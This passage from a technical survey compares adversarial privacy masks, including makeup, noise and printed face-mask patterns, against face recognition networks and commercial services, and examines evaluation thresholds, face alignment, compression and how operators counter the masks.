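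FaceNet is the most informative target because it differs most from the other networks. IR152, IRSE50 and MobileFace come from the same family of models and take the same input size, so each has two surrogates that closely resemble it, while FaceNet has none. *Adv-TGD* has a hit rate 26 points higher than DiffAM on IR152 but only about 1 point higher on FaceNet. Much of the recent progress may therefore come from fitting the three related networks better.

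### Thresholds and chosen people

At a true FAR of 0.01, about 1% of unmasked photos should pass as the chosen person, but the table shows 4.3%. The difference may arise because there are only five chosen people, and some of them may happen to resemble many others. The thresholds could also be too lenient.

Parlayıcı and colleagues found this problem in the thresholds that most of these papers share. The oldest code they could find with these values dates from 2021 and used aligned photos. Later tests often resize the whole photo or crop a box around the face, and the networks give unaligned photos of different people higher similarity scores. On whole photos from FFHQ, 2.3% to 5.4% of different-person pairs passed the shared thresholds, compared with 0.8% to 2.0% on aligned photos.

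A lenient threshold inflates impersonation rates. Parlayıcı and colleagues ran DiffAM and an earlier makeup method, AMT-GAN, then corrected the lenient thresholds and changed nothing else. The average impersonation rate fell by more than half, from 31.6% to 14.7% for DiffAM and from 30.2% to 14.1% for AMT-GAN.

Even the uncorrected DiffAM rate was far below the 75.8% that Sun and colleagues reported for CelebA-HQ. Parlayıcı and colleagues used the released code with its default makeup style. When they tried all five published styles with one chosen person, the average rose only from 33.8% to 40.0%, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

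Success also depended heavily on the chosen person. Against IRSE50, DiffAM's success rate ranged from 2% to 64% across four chosen people. If other methods vary this much, an average over five people could easily be off by 10 points, however many photos the test includes. For one chosen person, the rate against IRSE50 ranged from 49% to 81% depending on the makeup style, whereas Sun and colleagues had found a range of only 3 points across five styles.

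Published hit rates for the same method can differ between papers. AMT-GAN has a hit rate of 77.0% on IRSE50 in one paper and 53.3% in another, although both used CelebA-HQ and the same nominal thresholds. A difference of a few points between methods on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### How much the photo changes

The benchmark has no common limit on visible change. *Adv-TGD* measures the change with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

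PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / d)

where d is the root-mean-square change in pixel values. Solving for d gives the typical change for each method:

| Mask | Average hit rate | PSNR | Typical change (of 255) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | 50.0% | 33.2 dB | 5.6 | 0.92 |
| Adv-Diffusion | 57.1% | 27.9 dB | 10.3 | 0.81 |
| Adv-CPG | 79.5% | 28.2 dB | 9.9 | 0.90 |
| Adv-TGD | 85.9% | 28.2 dB | 9.9 | 0.98 |
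| DiffAIM | 83.0% | 24.4 dB | 15.4 | 0.74 |
| DiffAM | 74.4% | 20.5 dB | 24.0 | 0.89 |

TIP-IM changed the photos much less than the other methods, so its lower hit rate doesn't show that noise is less effective for the same amount of change. The amount of change also doesn't fully explain the hit rates, since Adv-Diffusion and *Adv-TGD* changed the photos by about the same amount but their hit rates differ by 29 points. The quality scores for DiffAM match the figures in Sun and colleagues' own paper, so the scores for all the methods may not come from the same photos.

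The area of the change also matters. In Sun and colleagues' tests, Adv-Makeup, which adds only eyeshadow, had a PSNR of 34.5 dB but an average hit rate of 14.7%. DiffAM, which applies makeup to the whole face, had a hit rate of 77.9%. In a test on IR152, *Adv-TGD* reached 77.5% when it edited only the pixels that most affected the surrogates. Editing the whole facial region raised the hit rate to 91.0% and lowered PSNR slightly, from 28.8 to 28.2 dB. Editing the whole image reduced PSNR to 23.5 dB without improving the hit rate.

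These scores don't show whether the result still looks like the user. *Adv-TGD* moves the user's jawline, eye shape and skin texture toward those of the chosen person but doesn't test whether people still recognize the user. A method that makes users unrecognizable to their friends would be a poor privacy tool, even if its images had a high SSIM. Makeup has a different drawback, because some styles remain conspicuous (*Flux-Guard*, 2026).

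### Smoother noise

Makeup masks have one advantage over ordinary noise, which is that small image shifts weaken them less. In Parlayıcı and colleagues' half-pixel shift test, AMT-GAN lost 2.0 points and DiffAM lost 1.2, while a standard momentum attack for dodging lost an average of 30.0. This supports the idea that broad changes survive better than fine noise.

Noise can also form broad, smooth patterns. Parlayıcı and colleagues computed the noise for the same momentum attack on a coarser 128 by 128 grid and enlarged it to fit the photo. The drop in success rate from the half-pixel shift shrank to 4.5 points, and the success rate without the shift rose slightly. The advantage therefore seems to come from smoothness, which doesn't require makeup or an image generator.

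In *DUNE*, Cho, Ko and colleagues (2026) found that smoother noise can also be less visible. After every step, they split each colour channel of a mask into simple patterns and kept only the strongest ones, which removed most of the fine detail. They tested dodging on 500 pairs of CelebA-HQ photos, using the same four networks and a budget of 16.

| Patterns kept per channel | Dodging success | PSNR | SSIM |
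|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86.10% | 27.78 dB | 0.652 |
| 45 | 87.90% | 29.99 dB | 0.774 |
| 20 | 88.25% | 30.95 dB | 0.827 |
| 11 | 85.50% | 31.47 dB | 0.854 |

The differences in success are small and could be due to chance, but the improvement in image quality is large. Ordinary noise masks evidently contain a lot of visible detail that contributes little to transfer, so a fair comparison with makeup should use smoothed noise.

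### Dodging and newer networks

A high impersonation rate doesn't guarantee privacy. If the user's embedding and the chosen person's are at a right angle, and a mask moves the photo's embedding halfway between them, the photo has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both. A system with a threshold of 0.30 would then accept it as either person. *Adv-TGD* penalizes similarity to the user but doesn't report how often the target model still recognizes the user.

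Parlayıcı and colleagues tested TIP-IM for dodging on aligned photos and found an average success rate of 42.9% across the four networks, about half the 80.2% from the original searches. The two rates measure different things, since the newer test compared each masked photo with its own clean version at a FAR of 0.01, while the original searches counted any case in which someone else was the top match. The decoy set and the number of surrogates also differed.

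The table gives the dodging rates of noise masks on aligned photos for the three newer networks that Parlayıcı and colleagues tested. Their face-weighted attack puts more of its budget on the face. "Through alignment" means that the attack included the alignment step in about half of its gradient calculations.

| Noise mask | ResNet-50 | MobileFaceNet | ResNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 0.6% | 5.9% | 0.7% |
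| Momentum, through alignment | 38.6% | 62.2% | 42.0% |
| Face-weighted | 25.8% | 73.1% | 20.5% |
| Face-weighted, through alignment | 81.6% | 97.5% | 78.4% |

All the surrogates were from the old group of four, so masks made on old networks can still transfer to newer ones. The result depends heavily on how the attack handles alignment and where it applies its perturbation budget. The plain momentum masks had succeeded 31% to 59% of the time on these networks when the photos were unaligned, so a test in the usual benchmark style would have missed their almost complete failure on aligned photos. Parlayıcı and colleagues didn't test AMT-GAN or DiffAM on the newer networks. The makeup masks resist small shifts, which is a reason to expect alignment to weaken them less, but it is little evidence of how well they would transfer to a newer model.

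## Tests on commercial services and through image processing

Companies such as Amazon and Microsoft have offered face comparison over the internet. A customer uploads two photos and gets back a similarity score, without learning which network produced it or how the software cropped the faces. A mask that fools such a service has transferred to a system its maker knows almost nothing about.

### Early tests on five services

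In 2020, Zhong and Deng sent impersonation pairs to the Chinese service Face++. Face++ returns each score with its thresholds for three false acceptance rates, so they could use those thresholds to count successful impersonations. They made each set of masks at ε = 10 on three ResNet-50 surrogates with different losses, using momentum, input variation and dropout.

| Surrogates trained on | Hit rate at FAR 0.00001 | At FAR 0.0001 | At FAR 0.001 |
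|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 56.7% | 69.8% | 83.8% |
| VGGFace2 | 71.3% | 80.5% | 88.3% |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 73.7% | 81.7% | 88.4% |

All the rates are almost exact multiples of 0.1%, which suggests that the test used about 1,000 pairs and that the margin of error is about 3 points. The choice of database mattered most at the strictest threshold, where MS-Celeb-1M surrogates beat WebFace surrogates by 17 points. At the most lenient threshold, the gap was under 5 points.

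A service's stated FAR may not hold for every set of photos. In 2026, Parlayıcı and colleagues sent Face++ 300 unmasked pairs of different people, and 1.7% were accepted as the same person at the threshold documented as a FAR of 0.001. That is about 17 times the stated rate, but too low to explain hit rates above 80%.

Zhong and Deng also built a public test set called TALFW (Transferable Adversarial LFW). The standard LFW test has 6,000 pairs drawn from 7,701 photos. Zhong and Deng looked for the smallest group of photos that would affect the most pairs, and altered 4,069. For each photo, they computed a mask on the aligned face using private surrogate models, then mapped the result back into the original photo. Each service received every pair only once, so the attack couldn't learn from its answers.

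| System | Accuracy on LFW | Accuracy on TALFW |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.47% | 69.28% |
| Microsoft | 98.12% | 70.93% |
| Baidu | 97.72% | 72.07% |
| Face++ | 96.95% | 73.90% |
| The four services combined | 99.65% | 72.33% |
| Public ArcFace ResNet-100 | 99.82% | 63.45% |

An accuracy of 70% is only 20 points better than accepting every pair, which scores 50% because half the pairs show the same person. The usual LFW procedure is to choose the threshold on nine tenths of the pairs and test it on the rest. Zhong and Deng used the same protocol for both sets, so they probably refitted each service's threshold to the masked photos. A customer with a fixed threshold could see many more errors.

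Combining the four services raised accuracy on LFW but not on TALFW, where the combination was about as accurate as the average service. The masks must have fooled the services on many of the same pairs. Checking a suspicious match on a second service would therefore give little protection against these masks.

In RobFR, Yang and colleagues tested Microsoft's and Tencent's face recognition services with LFW photos, using masks made on four public networks with landmark-guided cutout. Microsoft's service was wrong in 76.7% of dodging attempts and 65.0% of impersonation attempts, and Tencent's was wrong less often. These rates use one fixed threshold per service, chosen for its accuracy on unmasked LFW photos. The choice of threshold may explain much of the difference from TALFW, where Microsoft's service got 29% of pairs wrong, though the masks were different too.

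All these results describe the models that the services ran around 2020. The results include each service's name but not its model version, and a provider can replace its model without changing the name. Anyone who obtains the TALFW photos can repeat the test by sending the same 6,000 pairs to a current service.

### A lower score is not a failed match

Some tests, including the 2022 test of OPOM's person-specific masks, report only the average score. The OPOM test covered 50 people, with five test photos each, on Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu and Face++. A single surrogate trained on CASIA-WebFace wasn't good enough for these services, so the test used masks from surrogates trained on three databases. The average similarity between photos of the same person fell substantially, but the average doesn't show how often the services would still have recognized a user.

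A service's threshold shows how large the difference can be. *AEGIS* (2025), which protects three-dimensional facial avatars, uses a Face++ threshold of 62.3 out of 100 for a FAR of 0.001. Unmasked avatars scored 93.9 on average, and Face++ matched every one to the right person. Suppose a mask lowers the average for ten photos to 70. Very different outcomes fit that average:

| Scores of the ten masked photos | Average | Photos still recognized |
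|---|---|---|
| All at 70 | 70 | 10 |
| Five at 92, five at 48 | 70 | 5 |
| Three at 94, seven at 59.7 | 70 | 3 |

In the first case, the score drops by 24 points but the mask protects nobody. An average below the threshold doesn't guarantee protection either. If six photos score 40 and four score 90, the average is 60, but Face++ still recognizes the person in the four that score 90.

The scale of the score is another problem. *Breaking High Confidence* (2026) describes a commercial score as

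score = g(cos θ)

where cos θ is the similarity of the two embeddings and g is a conversion function inside the service. If g is flat near the top and steep in the middle, a large change in similarity may barely lower a high score, while a small change can halve a middling one. Scores from different services are also not comparable. Yang and colleagues' best thresholds were 0.326 for Microsoft and 51.23 for Tencent, which use different ranges.

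*Flux-Guard*, from June 2026, has the same problem. It reports average confidence on Face++ and on Aliyun, Alibaba's cloud service, for photos that impersonate a chosen person. High averages suggest that the service rates the photos as similar to that person, but they don't show the hit rate or whether the service would still match the photos to the person actually photographed.

### Dodging on Face++ and Amazon in 2026

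Parlayıcı and colleagues counted failures and found that plain noise masks did badly on Face++, a commercial service. In a laboratory test that simply shrank the whole photo, masks from a momentum attack with a budget of 16 dodged recognition 72.0% of the time. The same kind of mask succeeded only 13.1% of the time on Face++, and 13.0% in a second laboratory test that detected, aligned and cropped the face first.

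Amazon Rekognition also recognized most of the masked photos. One set of masks scored 100.0% in the whole-photo test but 18.0% on Amazon, and another scored 72.0% but 8.0% on Amazon. Even the laboratory test with alignment differed from Amazon's results by an average of 23.8 points, compared with 7.2 points for Face++. Amazon's rates are less certain because Parlayıcı and colleagues couldn't find a single threshold that gave a FAR of 1% and had to use a range.

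The 2020 and 2026 tests differed too much for the fall between them to show that the services have become harder to fool. The 2020 masks came from a stronger attack, which used dropout and input variation, and Zhong and Deng mostly measured impersonation. For TALFW, they also computed the masks on aligned faces, which suits a service that aligns photos before comparing them. When Parlayıcı and colleagues included alignment in the calculation, dodging success on Face++ rose by 27.3 points for one attack and 43.4 for another, so a service's handling of the photo can matter as much as its network.

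### Finding and cropping the face

The October 2025 study by Croft and colleagues measured how finding, cropping and resizing the face affect a mask. It used the same ArcFace network throughout.

Croft and colleagues used ten photos each of 300 people from CelebA-HQ, at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They masked the gallery photos with a momentum attack, TIP-IM and a single-network version of LowKey. They repeated each attack with seven face detectors and four resizing methods, then searched the gallery using clean probes. They set a separate threshold for each preprocessing method, at a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 0.05.

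The table shows LowKey's success rates by the detector used to make the mask (rows) and the detector used by the recognition system (columns).

| Made with | MTCNN | OpenCV | Dlib | MediaPipe | YOLO | Centerface | RetinaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 66% | 96% | 95% | 98% | 94% | 99% |
| OpenCV | 94% | 100% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| Dlib | 53% | 23% | 100% | 96% | 47% | 83% | 48% |
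| MediaPipe | 57% | 22% | 99% | 100% | 53% | 85% | 54% |
| YOLO | 100% | 67% | 95% | 96% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Centerface | 58% | 22% | 80% | 84% | 51% | 100% | 53% |
| RetinaFace | 100% | 64% | 95% | 96% | 100% | 93% | 100% |

Masks almost always worked when the target system used the same face detector they were made with. Masks made with MediaPipe or Centerface weakened the most, and their success rate fell to 22% on a system with OpenCV. MTCNN, YOLO and RetinaFace crop faces in similar ways, and masks transferred almost perfectly among them. But crop overlap doesn't predict transfer well in general. For masks made with Centerface, it explained only about 15% of the variation in how much the attack weakened.

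A mask can lose much of its effect on similarity scores while its success rate stays high. LowKey lowered a photo's similarity to its original from 1 to −0.58, a shift of 1.58, when the masking tool and the recognition system both used MTCNN. When the recognition system used Dlib instead, the similarity fell only to 0.56, a shift of 0.44, or about 28% of the earlier shift. This loss occurred even on the same network for which Croft and colleagues had made the mask. The success rate was still 96%.

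The columns are hard to compare. Masks made with Centerface left the average similarity to the original photo almost the same under Dlib (0.72) and OpenCV (0.71), but they counted as successful 80% of the time under Dlib and 22% under OpenCV, so the thresholds must differ a lot between detectors. Croft and colleagues give no failure rates for unmasked photos, so the system may have missed some of the photos counted as successes under Dlib even without a mask. The thresholds also explain much of the gap between LowKey's results for Dlib and OpenCV, since the similarities were closer, at 0.68 and 0.52.

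The resizing method made little difference. Under most combinations of bilinear, bicubic and area resizing, similarities for the same attack stayed within a few hundredths of each other. The exception was the momentum attack with nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies single pixels instead of averaging. The masks from this attack left similarity at 0.87 even when the recognition system resized the photo in the same way, so the attack had failed and the result is weak evidence about transfer.

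Masks can also interfere with face detection. In the main test, the recognition system used the crop from the clean photo, but a real system has only the masked photo. When Croft and colleagues ran MTCNN on the masked photos, the detected region shifted slightly, with 93% to 94% overlap with the original. The shift raised LowKey's similarity from −0.58 to −0.30 and the momentum attack's from −0.16 to 0.00, so the rates in the table may somewhat overstate how well the masks work.

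Croft and colleagues' remedy was to average over nine versions of this preprocessing. For masks that originally used MTCNN, these are the results on a system with OpenCV, the most difficult change:

| Attack | Success before | Success after | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowKey | 66% | 90% | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Momentum | 69% | 89% | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| TIP-IM | 84% | 90% | 0.22 | 0.16 |

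The largest gain in success rate is 24 points, slightly below the 27% reported in the abstract. The remedy weakened LowKey on MTCNN, where the similarity rose from −0.58 to −0.17, but the success rate stayed at 100%. The detectors used to make the improved masks came from the same software library as the test detectors, so the results don't show how well the remedy works on an unseen detector.

Croft and colleagues also report inconsistent figures for the strength of their masks. They give budgets of 8 and 12, but an average PSNR of about 12.5 decibels, which would mean that pixel values typically changed by about 60, more than either budget allows. If the masks were that strong, a fainter mask would probably lose more of its effect when the detector changes.

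### Aligning the face

Croft and colleagues used photos that were already aligned and did not study the alignment step. Parlayıcı and colleagues included it in their test of 1,000 FFHQ portraits. They scored the same masked files twice, first after shrinking the whole photo and then after detecting, aligning and cropping the face. Averaged over the four usual networks, dodging success fell from 54.8% to 24.4% with plain momentum masks, but only from 92.9% to 86.0% with their face-weighted masks.

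To find the cause, they added the parts of the realistic procedure one at a time, using 300 photos. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, after each addition.

| Part added | Plain momentum | Face-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping only the cropped area | −4.7 | −0.4 |
| Resampling the face as alignment does | −26.6 | −9.5 |
| Rotating the face | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| Finding landmarks on the masked photo | +1.8 | +3.8 |
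| Total | −30.9 | −6.6 |

Most of the loss comes from resampling. The whole-photo test shrinks 256 pixels to 112, while alignment shrinks a region of about 199 pixels to the same size. Alignment therefore makes the face 1.28 times larger in the network's input, and the network samples the mask at different points. The order of the steps can affect these figures but is unlikely to change which step matters most.

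Detecting the landmarks on the masked photo made Parlayıcı and colleagues' masks more effective, which seems to contradict Croft and colleagues. The masks moved the landmarks by an average of 2.56 pixels, which left the face poorly aligned and harder to recognize. Croft and colleagues had fitted their masks to an exact crop, so the masks no longer lined up when the crop moved. Parlayıcı and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting theirs to the whole photo.

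Alignment can also make a mask work better. TIP-IM computes its masks on aligned faces, and its dodging rate was 42.9% on aligned photos but 17.8% in the whole-photo test. The usual benchmark procedure therefore favours masks designed for whole photos over masks designed for the aligned faces that real systems use, rather than inflating every result.

The size of the loss depends on the perturbation budget ε. In a separate run with plain momentum masks, alignment lowered the success rate by 2.7 points at ε = 8, 22.2 points at ε = 16 and 5.2 points at ε = 32. The masks rarely worked in either test at ε = 8 and nearly always worked in both at ε = 32. The change in cosine similarity stayed between 0.028 and 0.037 across the three budgets. The percentage loss at one budget therefore poorly predicts the loss at another.

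Alignment largely removes the differences between detectors. When Parlayıcı and colleagues replaced MTCNN with RetinaFace, the plain momentum masks scored 25.2% instead of 24.4%. These two detectors were already similar in Croft and colleagues' test, so a less similar pair would be a harder test. But alignment moves the eyes, nose and mouth to fixed positions whatever crop the detector proposes, which should make the choice of detector matter less.

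Including alignment in the mask calculation, with the landmarks shifted randomly each time by a typical distance of 1.5 pixels, raised the success rate on aligned photos from 24.4% to 74.6% for plain momentum masks and from 86.0% to 98.2% for face-weighted masks. Random changes of scale, without any alignment, achieved about half of the gain for face-weighted masks. Including alignment also worked with RetinaFace, which was not used to make the masks.

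These tests compare a masked photo with its own clean version. Someone searching for a person usually has other photos, so Parlayıcı and colleagues also tested 142 people from CelebA-HQ against one to nine other photos of each. The mask succeeded only if none of them matched. Alignment still lowered the success rate of the plain momentum masks by 27.5 points, compared with 37.5 points when the masked photo was matched against its clean version. This test is closer to what a face search engine does, but an engine may hold many more photos of the person. The tests on Amazon, Microsoft and the other services all compared pairs of photos, so their success rates don't apply directly to search engines.

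### Compression and mask removal

Websites often compress uploaded photos. JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks and stores their fine detail less precisely, which can destroy part of a noise mask. Zhong and Deng tested this effect on TALFW with an ArcFace ResNet-50. They set the strength of each image-processing treatment so that accuracy on ordinary LFW photos stayed above 99%.

| Treatment before recognition | Accuracy on LFW | Accuracy on TALFW |
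|---|---|---|
| None | 99.78% | 54.15% |
| JPEG at quality 20 of 100 | 99.55% | 73.93% |
| Gaussian blur | 99.57% | 77.95% |

Compression recovered about 43% of the accuracy lost to the masks, and blur recovered about 52%. Neither did much harm to ordinary photos, so someone running a recognition system could apply them to every image. But the compression was heavy (quality 20), and the system still got about a quarter of the pairs wrong.

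Yang and colleagues measured how much stronger a mask must be to work despite image processing. With full access to the network, dodging needed a median change of 2.77 pixel values through JPEG compression and 4.56 through random resizing and padding, compared with at most 1.78 on networks without this processing. The larger changes leave less of the usual budget of 8 to make up for losses in transfer.

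Compression probably can't explain the losses that Parlayıcı and colleagues found. They also tested JPEG compression at several strengths and found that their improved masks were not unusually fragile. A mask can therefore survive compression and still fail when the system aligns the face.

An operator can also try to remove the mask on purpose. *AEGIS* tests its protection against 49 image changes, including several denoising methods, repeated JPEG compression, and neural networks that restore damaged faces or sharpen small images. It also combines several changes to imitate what social media and messaging apps do to a photo. This is more realistic than testing a single change, since a photo may go through several apps before anyone searches for it.

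Diffusion models can also remove a mask. The operator adds random noise to the photo and has the model produce a clean image from it. Under *Adv-TGD*'s noise formula, with α = 0.9 and pixel values scaled to between −1 and 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 40 on the 0-to-255 scale. The formula also shrinks a mask of strength 8 to about 7.6, so the noise is roughly five times as strong. The model then fills in the detail from what it has learned about faces, so it is unlikely to reproduce the mask.

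More noise should remove more of the mask, but it also changes the facial features, as it did with DiffAM, so the result may no longer match the person. Smooth masks and makeup should be harder to remove than masks made of fine noise, because a pattern that covers many neighbouring pixels remains visible through random noise. Makeup also looks natural on a face, so the model may keep it.

### Printing a pattern and facing a camera

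A printed pattern has to remain effective despite changes in colour, lighting, distance and head position. In *Adversarial Mask*, Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021) designed a pattern for wearable face masks, which the COVID-19 pandemic had made common. The pattern covers the lower half of the face and is universal, so anyone can wear the same design.

They computed the pattern using 500 photos of 100 people. In each step, software fitted the pattern to a 3D model of each face, varied its position and brightness at random, and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting face's embedding and the person's usual one. The attack then changed the pattern to lower the average similarity. A small penalty for sharp colour changes kept the pattern smooth enough to print.

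On digital photos of new people, the universal pattern lowered the average similarity from about 0.7 to about 0.1 on its surrogate, a 100-layer ArcFace ResNet. A pattern made for one person lowered it only about 0.1 further. The universal pattern also transferred to shallower ArcFace networks, but its effect weakened as depth decreased. The average similarity was 0.168 with 50 layers, 0.182 with 34 and 0.282 with 18.

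Transfer also depended on the loss function. Zolfi and colleagues made another pattern on a network trained with MagFace, a loss that also takes image quality into account. Its average score was 0.065 on that network, but it worked less well on ArcFace (0.255) and CosFace (0.200). This may be partly because its colours were completely different from those of the ArcFace and CosFace patterns. An average of 0.255 would still hide many wearers, since the threshold for the 100-layer ArcFace network in the camera trial was 0.38. All nine networks were ResNets, so these results don't show how well the pattern would work against other architectures.

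For the camera trial, 15 men and 15 women walked down a corridor past a network camera, once wearing each type of mask. The system recognized a person in a frame if the similarity exceeded 0.38, a threshold that gave a false acceptance rate of 1%. It identified a person only after recognizing them in at least seven of ten consecutive frames.

| What the person wore | Frames recognized |
|---|---|
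| Nothing | 74.83% |
| Worn mask with random colours | 54.76% |
| Plain blue worn mask | 53.04% |
| Worn mask with a man's lower face | 30.85% |
| Worn mask with a woman's lower face | 28.36% |
| Adversarial pattern on fabric | 5.72% |
| Adversarial pattern on paper | 4.61% |

The fabric version hid 29 of the 30 people, while none of the ordinary designs hid more than five. With so few people, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 83% to almost 100%. The controls show that covering the face and printing someone else's features on the mask explain part of the effect, but not most of it. Fabric did slightly worse than paper, probably because the printer couldn't reproduce the colours as accurately on fabric.

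The live system used the same network that Zolfi and colleagues had used to make the pattern, so the 29 out of 30 figure is a white-box result. They later ran the recorded faces through other networks and found a similar effect. This is better evidence of transfer than a purely digital test because the recordings include real fabric, lighting and movement. But all the faces had come through the same camera and face detector, and a different system could crop or align them differently.

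The operator of such a system could also remove the pattern from images without retraining the network. Zolfi and colleagues used software to cover the pattern in each frame with a digital image of a plain blue mask. This raised the share of recognized frames from 5.72% to 57.3%, slightly above the share for people wearing a real blue mask.

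## Masks against later models and models trained to resist them

A user masks a photo once, before posting it. Anyone who copies the photo can run a recognition model on it years later, even one that didn't exist when the user computed the mask. The user can switch to a better mask for new photos but can't change the copies that other people already have.

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a game in rounds. In each round, users post newly masked photos, and the operator of a recognition system adds them to the photos already collected. If the operator finds a model in round 10 that resists every mask from the first five rounds, the operator can build the gallery from those five rounds and ignore everything posted since. Faces change slowly, so the old photos stay useful for many years, and a mask fails if the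 operator finds even one model in that time that resists it.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this argument on Fawkes and LowKey, two public tools that mask the photos a system learns from, but not the probes.

### How Fawkes and LowKey compute their masks

Fawkes moves the user's photos toward another person. The tool, which Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, introduced, compares the user's photos with a random selection of people from a public database and picks someone whose average embedding is far from all of them. It then pairs each photo x with a photo t of that person and solves

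minimize ‖f(x + δ) − f(t)‖ subject to DSSIM(x, x + δ) < 0.007

DSSIM measures how different two images look, so there is no separate limit on each pixel value. A system that learns from the altered photos links the user's name to the wrong region of the embedding space. A clean photo of the user should then map closer to somebody else in that space.

Masks computed on ordinary surrogates shifted the embedding much less on other networks than on the surrogates themselves. Demontis and colleagues had linked robust surrogates to better transfer, so Shan and colleagues trained their surrogates to resist attacks before computing the masks. Protection was then at least 95% for every pairing of four surrogates with four target extractors. The target systems were closed-set classifiers, each with a trained final layer on top of an extractor.

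The commercial test involved uploading 50 masked photos of one co-author and searching with 32 clean ones. Masks made with an ordinary surrogate model protected 100% of the clean photos on Microsoft's service, 34% on Amazon's and none on Face++. Masks made with the robust surrogate protected 100% on all three services.

LowKey pushes each photo away from its own original instead of toward a decoy. Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, compute the masked photo x′ by solving

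maximize (1/2n) Σ_i [‖f_i(A(x)) − f_i(A(x′))‖² + ‖f_i(A(x)) − f_i(A(B(x′)))‖²] − α·LPIPS(x, x′)

Here A finds, aligns and resizes the face, B blurs the photo, and LPIPS penalizes visible change. The blur makes the mask smoother and helps it survive filtering. The n = 4 surrogates combine two 152-layer architectures with the ArcFace and CosFace losses. LowKey has no fixed perturbation budget, so some photos change more than others.

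Cherepanova and colleagues used FaceScrub, a set of photos of 530 celebrities, and masked every gallery photo of 100 of them. The Amazon gallery also held a million distractors. The table shows how often each service still found the right person.

| Service and test | Unmasked gallery | Masked with Fawkes | Masked with LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, top match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, top 50 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
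| Microsoft, top match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

These results for Fawkes are far worse than the 100% protection in its own test, even though Cherepanova and colleagues used the tool's strongest setting. The celebrities probably had more gallery photos each than the co-author did, which gives a search more chances to find one that still matches. A test on a single person is also weak evidence about everyone else. The distractors can't explain the difference, since more strangers should make protection easier.

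LowKey's protection depended on visible changes. When Cherepanova and colleagues raised α, the weight of the penalty on such changes, from 0.05 to 0.08, the rate at which Amazon placed the right person among its 50 best matches rose from 2.4% to 17.2%. In a smaller test with large photos, the rate was 32.5%. LowKey also transferred well in the laboratory, where the rate was only 2.4% to 4.2% on four networks outside the ensemble. But those networks were fairly easy targets because they shared their training database and losses with the surrogates.

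### The retest with later models

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also used FaceScrub. In each run, they masked all the photos of one celebrity that the system learned from, about 70% of that person's total, and no photos of the other 529 celebrities. The system then matched each of the celebrity's remaining, unmasked photos to the nearest embedding. The error rate, averaged over 20 celebrities, is the share of these photos matched to the wrong person, so it measures how often masking the gallery photos protected the celebrity.

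They compared seven extractors in order of publication: FaceNet, WebFace, VGG-Face, Celeb1M, ArcFace, MagFace and CLIP. The last is an image-and-text model that they adapted to faces. These are the main error rates that they give as numbers:

| Extractor | Masks | Error without masks | Error with masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | Fawkes 0.3, Fawkes 1.0 or LowKey | 8% | 55% to 77% |
| Celeb1M | Fawkes 1.0 | – | 100% |
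| Celeb1M | Half Fawkes 0.3, half Fawkes 1.0 | – | 6% |
| CLIP, not adapted to faces | LowKey | 17% | 29% |
| CLIP, adapted to faces | LowKey | 8% | 16% |

Fawkes 0.3, the original release from July 2020, raised the error rate substantially only on WebFace, its surrogate extractor. Fawkes 1.0, from April 2021, used Celeb1M as a surrogate and also transferred to FaceNet, VGG-Face and ArcFace, but it failed on MagFace and CLIP. LowKey worked on all the conventional face networks, including MagFace, and failed only on CLIP.

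The adapted CLIP model took some work. Training it on two face databases raised its accuracy above 95% but removed most of its resistance to masks. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues then averaged the weights of the two versions:

θ = 0.6·θ_adapted + 0.4·θ_original

This model recognized 92% of clean photos when the gallery photos had no masks and 84% when they had LowKey masks. LowKey doubled the error rate from 8% to 16%, but that is too little to protect users reliably.

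The models' release dates are weaker evidence than their order suggests. MagFace appeared in March 2021, a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP appeared in the same month as LowKey. Fawkes 0.3 also failed on older networks. These failures show poor transfer to different networks, which may have nothing to do with when those networks were released. They still support the argument, because an operator in early 2021 wouldn't have had to wait long for a model that resisted either tool.

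Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran a test that covers a longer period, but on object classifiers. They altered photos using four surrogate networks from 2015, with a perturbation budget of 16, and tried them on later networks. Top-5 accuracy was 36% for a network from December 2015 and 86% for a vision transformer from October 2020. It didn't rise steadily in between, as it was 79% for one network from 2018 and 61% for two from 2019. The network with the highest accuracy was also the only transformer, while all four surrogates were convolutional, so the change of architecture may matter more than the five years.

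Mixing photos that have old and new masks is the most direct test of whether an update can help. Fawkes 1.0 gave complete protection on Celeb1M when all the photos had the new mask. When half the photos still had the old mask, the error rate was 6%, because a clean probe could match those photos. People who had used the first version therefore couldn't regain their privacy by installing the second.

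### Training a model on the masks

An operator who doesn't want to wait for a later model can run the public masking tool and train on its output. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues took photos of 265 FaceScrub celebrities, masked many of them with Fawkes and LowKey, and trained the WebFace extractor to give each person's clean and masked photos the same label. They used a temporary 265-output classification layer and removed it after 500 training steps. After this training, celebrities outside the group who used any of the three masks had an error rate no higher than that of an average person without a mask.

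This is easier than ordinary adversarial training, in which the attacker can respond to each change in the model, because the masks here stay fixed. The new extractor also resisted all three masks on a second set of celebrity photos, which it had not trained on.

They also trained a small network to detect masked photos, using 25 people for training and 20 others for testing. It found 99.8% of the photos masked by LowKey or by Fawkes at its strongest setting, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were masked. A detector trained only on Fawkes masks was 99.4% accurate on LowKey masks, but one trained only on LowKey masks missed more than half of the photos masked by Fawkes.

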